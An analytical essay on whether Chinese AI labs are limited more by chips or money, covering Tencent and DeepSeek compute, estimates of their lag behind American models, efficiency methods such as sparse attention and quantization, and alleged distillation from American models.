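Tencent is the clearest case of a company limited by chips. Its capex drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. It had enough money, since China's large technology companies still had plenty of free cash flow that year. Rhodium contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has better access to data centers abroad. The two companies faced the same economy and investors, so chips are the most likely reason for the difference in capex.

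Chip supply improved in 2026, with SMIC making more chips. Rhodium expected AI capex in China to grow by 103%, compared with 33% in 2025. Tencent's capex in the third quarter was more than six times what it was a year earlier. The large companies kept increasing their spending even as their free cash flow turned negative, whereas companies short of money would be expected to cut it.

The rise in 2026 is weaker evidence than the dip in 2025, because in the same period demand for AI grew, chip components became more expensive, and lenders and stock market investors were willing to provide more money. The H200 explains little of the rise. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, Tencent's 10,000 chips would have cost $300 million, or about 2.5% of its third-quarter capex.

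DeepSeek seems to have been short of chips too. When Liang spoke to investors on 20 May, most of its chips had arrived in the previous two months, before the outside money did. He also said that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new servers pay for themselves in about ten months. Few investments pay off that fast, so DeepSeek should have no trouble financing more servers for paying customers if it can find servers to buy. This argument doesn't apply to chips used for research, which earn nothing directly.

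Zhipu and MiniMax, by contrast, are probably limited more by money. Their research budgets would rent only tens of thousands of H100s, and large Chinese cloud companies have many more chips than that. With more money, they could probably outbid other customers for those chips, but another Chinese company would then have fewer. This would change who trains models in China more than how much training takes place.

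Wright's prediction is about a later stage, when chips are easier to get. In Rhodium's most favourable scenario for China, the American lead in computing power shrinks to 3 times by 2030. But Chinese companies currently invest only about a sixth as much as American ones in AI infrastructure, so they would need much more money to use all the chips in that scenario. His prediction would be tested if the stock market stayed weak while Chinese chip production grew.

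### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Epoch AI puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, though *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports his estimate as six to 18 months for the whole Chinese industry.

Epoch AI compares public models by their test results. A lab can do well on mathematics and coding tests and still be much further behind on long, messy tasks with no answer key. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased American models, such as the one Anthropic charted in November.

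The two estimates don't compare the same labs either. Epoch AI uses the best model from any Chinese lab, which may not be DeepSeek's. Liang was also telling investors why DeepSeek needed more computing power, so he had a reason to emphasise the gap, although most founders seeking money would be tempted to play it down.

According to the minutes, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the leading American labs' computing power. Labs keep finding methods that need less computing power for the same result. If the shortage were the only reason for the lag, DeepSeek would catch up with today's American models once the computing power needed to match them had fallen twentyfold. For that to take 12 to 18 months, the amount needed would have to fall by a factor of 7 to 20 every year, which is fast but imaginable.

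The same reasoning doesn't work for a lag of four months, because even with the national gap of about 6 times, the requirement would have to fall more than 200-fold a year. So either test results make Chinese models look closer than they are, or the labs have other ways to make up for their lack of computing power, or, probably, both.

### How labs with less money stayed close

National chip totals exaggerate the difference between individual training runs. AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many users, so the leading American lab doesn't train with all of America's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a single training run less than they affect an entire industry. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one good model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and serving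 customers.

Chinese labs have also designed models that need less computing power. DeepSeek's models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the company has also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In a text of 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention makes about 5 billion comparisons. If the model compares each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, it makes about 200 million, plus a first pass to choose them that takes less computation than ordinary attention.

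Another method, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters. Moonshot has used it both during and after training, though some research has found that very low precision makes models worse, according to Chan.

American labs use similar methods, so Chinese labs gain an advantage only where their methods are better. Liang thinks they are, because American labs have had less need to economise. But he also said that running the same model would probably cost Alibaba or Tencent several times as much as it costs DeepSeek. That suggests the advantage belongs to a few good engineering teams more than to Chinese labs in general.

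Published research lets labs share the cost of finding these methods. Zhipu, for example, adopted DeepSeek's version of attention. The leading American labs sell access to most of their best models without releasing the weights, so Chinese labs may now learn more from one another than from American ones.

Chinese labs save little on costs other than computing. Salaries are a small part of DeepSeek's spending, according to the minutes, and expert data labelling is no cheaper in China.

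### Training on American models' outputs

American labs say that Chinese competitors have also copied from them through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This can save a lot of money, because the lab can ask the stronger model and keep the good answers instead of paying experts to write worked solutions or having its own model make thousands of attempts.

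Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. The three American companies have begun sharing information to stop it.

Chan takes the allegations of distillation seriously but doubts that it explains most of the labs' progress. He told Congress that distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Distillation also can't explain why DeepSeek's models are so cheap to run, since copying a model's answers doesn't reveal how to run a model efficiently. It better explains strong test results in areas such as coding, where good examples are expensive to produce.

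### Will this keep working as research budgets grow?

So far, the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones, even though American labs' computing budgets grew enormously in 2026. But distillation works only with models that a lab can query, so it stops working if American labs block its accounts or keep their best models to themselves. A lab that relies on distillation will also tend to stay at least one release behind.

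Efficient designs should last longer, because they get more out of whatever computing power a lab has, but labs still need to test new ideas. If an American lab can run 20 times as many experiments, it is likely to find more of the improvements that only show up in large models. Liang's plan to reduce the lag to three to six months therefore depends on more chips as well as better methods.

The biggest threat to this approach is AI that does AI research. A lab could then turn computing power directly into research by running more copies of its best model, and competitors could not copy the results if the lab kept them secret. Rhodium's December report leaves open whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage or the effects would come gradually.

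Liang is more hopeful about labs with few chips. He thinks the next major advance will be models that keep learning after training, and said nobody has found a method that works. According to The Low Down's translation, he told investors that this research needs ideas more than chips, and that DeepSeek encourages many of its researchers to think about it. A method would still have to work in large models, and testing that would take computing power DeepSeek lacks.
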